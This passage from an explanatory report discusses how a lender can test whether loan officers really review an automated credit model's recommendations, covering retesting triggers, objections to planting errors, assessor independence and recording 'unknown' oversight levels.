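Its record should also give the model's version, the average caseload, the number of officers and how long they had been in the job, because the result may go out of date when these change. If the lender replaces the model, the officers may trust the new one more or less than the old. If it doubles each officer's caseload, the time spent on each application may fall from four minutes to two. If half the officers leave, the result may not apply to their replacements. A lender could decide in advance when to repeat the test, such as when caseload rises by a fifth or when a third of the staff have changed,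 and at least once a year.

Some changes need no new test. If the lender lowers the limit for automatic refusal from 30 to 25 per cent, it can update its record the same day to put the affected applications on the autonomous path.

### Objections to testing

The 50 per cent threshold is arbitrary, although there is some sense in it, since below that point officers let most of the wrong recommendations stand. Any threshold above 37 per cent would give this lender the same classification, and it would have a hard time arguing that officers who miss two-thirds of plain errors are judging independently. The choice of threshold matters for a lender whose officers catch 30 of 60 errors. That lender can publish the figure so that readers can decide for themselves which label fits.

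The time required is a more serious objection. In the example, deciding first adds about four minutes to each of 900 reviews, or 60 hours. Preparing the planted cases takes 30 hours, the two underwriters need 20, the officers spend four hours on the cases, and the comparison group needs ten. The total is 124 hours, about a tenth of the 1,200 that officers spend on reviews in a year. But full checks would take 3,000 hours, so the lender saves 1,800 hours a year by reviewing quickly, and it can reasonably use some of that time to find out what it loses by not doing full checks.

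A smaller test is often enough. If officers had caught five errors out of 20, the interval would have run from 11 to 47 per cent, which still supports "influential" under the agreed rule. A lender needs large samples mainly to defend a claim near the threshold. A lender with three officers and thirty applications a month could not hide even 20 planted cases, so it would do better to skip the test and accept the higher level.

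Reviewers who know about a test may also work more carefully than usual. If so, the 25 per cent overstates their usual catch rate, and the case for "influential" is stronger. The problem is worse for a lender with a good result, because 50 catches out of 60 might reflect an unusually careful three months. The assessor can check by comparing the logs from before and during the test. If officers normally open the attachments in a third of cases but open them in two-thirds during the test, the catch rate applies to little beyond the test period.

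The last objection is that planted errors could harm applicants. If the assessor had put false recommendations on live applications, officers would have wrongly refused 45 real people. Using altered copies of closed files avoids this, as long as the software blocks letters, credit searches and reports to credit agencies for those cases. The lender still needs a lawful basis for reusing customers' data, and real applicants may wait slightly longer while officers work on the test files.

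The lender should tell the officers that it plants errors from time to time, without saying when, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. This is fairer to the officers and also protects the test, since officers who fear for their jobs might start rejecting recommendations at random to look independent.

### Who should assess

The people who know a system best are often poorly placed to classify it because they have a stake in the result. A product manager may have promised the board that the model is advisory, and a head of lending may have a target for decisions per day. They should answer the assessor's questions but should not choose the sample of decisions to review.

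New York's rule for bias auditors is a sensible starting point. It excludes anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. But *Auditing Work* found that some employers at first used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor. One auditor said the guidance on selecting data was so loose that it would be easy to pick rows that gave "stellar results".

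Outside assessors face difficulties too. Auditors in New York struggled to get data from vendors, who worried about trade secrets. An outside assessor may also miss a path such as the 700 closed applications, which a clerk could easily have pointed out. And an assessor whom the lender chooses and pays has a reason to please the lender.

For routine checks, a lender could use an internal audit team that does not report to the head of lending. It should bring in an outside assessor when a lower level would take away people's rights, such as notice of an automated refusal or a chance to have a person reconsider it. In either case, the assessor should draw the sample, prepare the errors and keep the list of right answers. The regulator can then use a written method to repeat a small part of the test. The Comptroller's auditors found that the city department had not used its own formal workbook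 when it reviewed 32 companies, which is a warning against working without a written method.

### When evidence is missing

Most organisations have never run such tests, and some can't tell who looked at a case. They should report the level as "unknown" and apply the safeguards of the highest level that the facts allow. If an officer must decide each case but nobody has tested the review, that level is influential. If the records don't show whether anyone examined the case before the outcome took effect, that level is autonomous. This gives the organisation a reason to collect evidence, because only evidence can lower the level.

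An "unknown" should be recorded with the number of cases affected, the reason for the gap and the date of the next test, or it may become permanent. Regulators could ask organisations that claim an exemption for the same entry. In New York, a public list of employers that had judged their hiring tool exempt, with a one-line explanation for each, would have let the Cornell researchers distinguish those employers from the ones that had no tool or had never considered the question.
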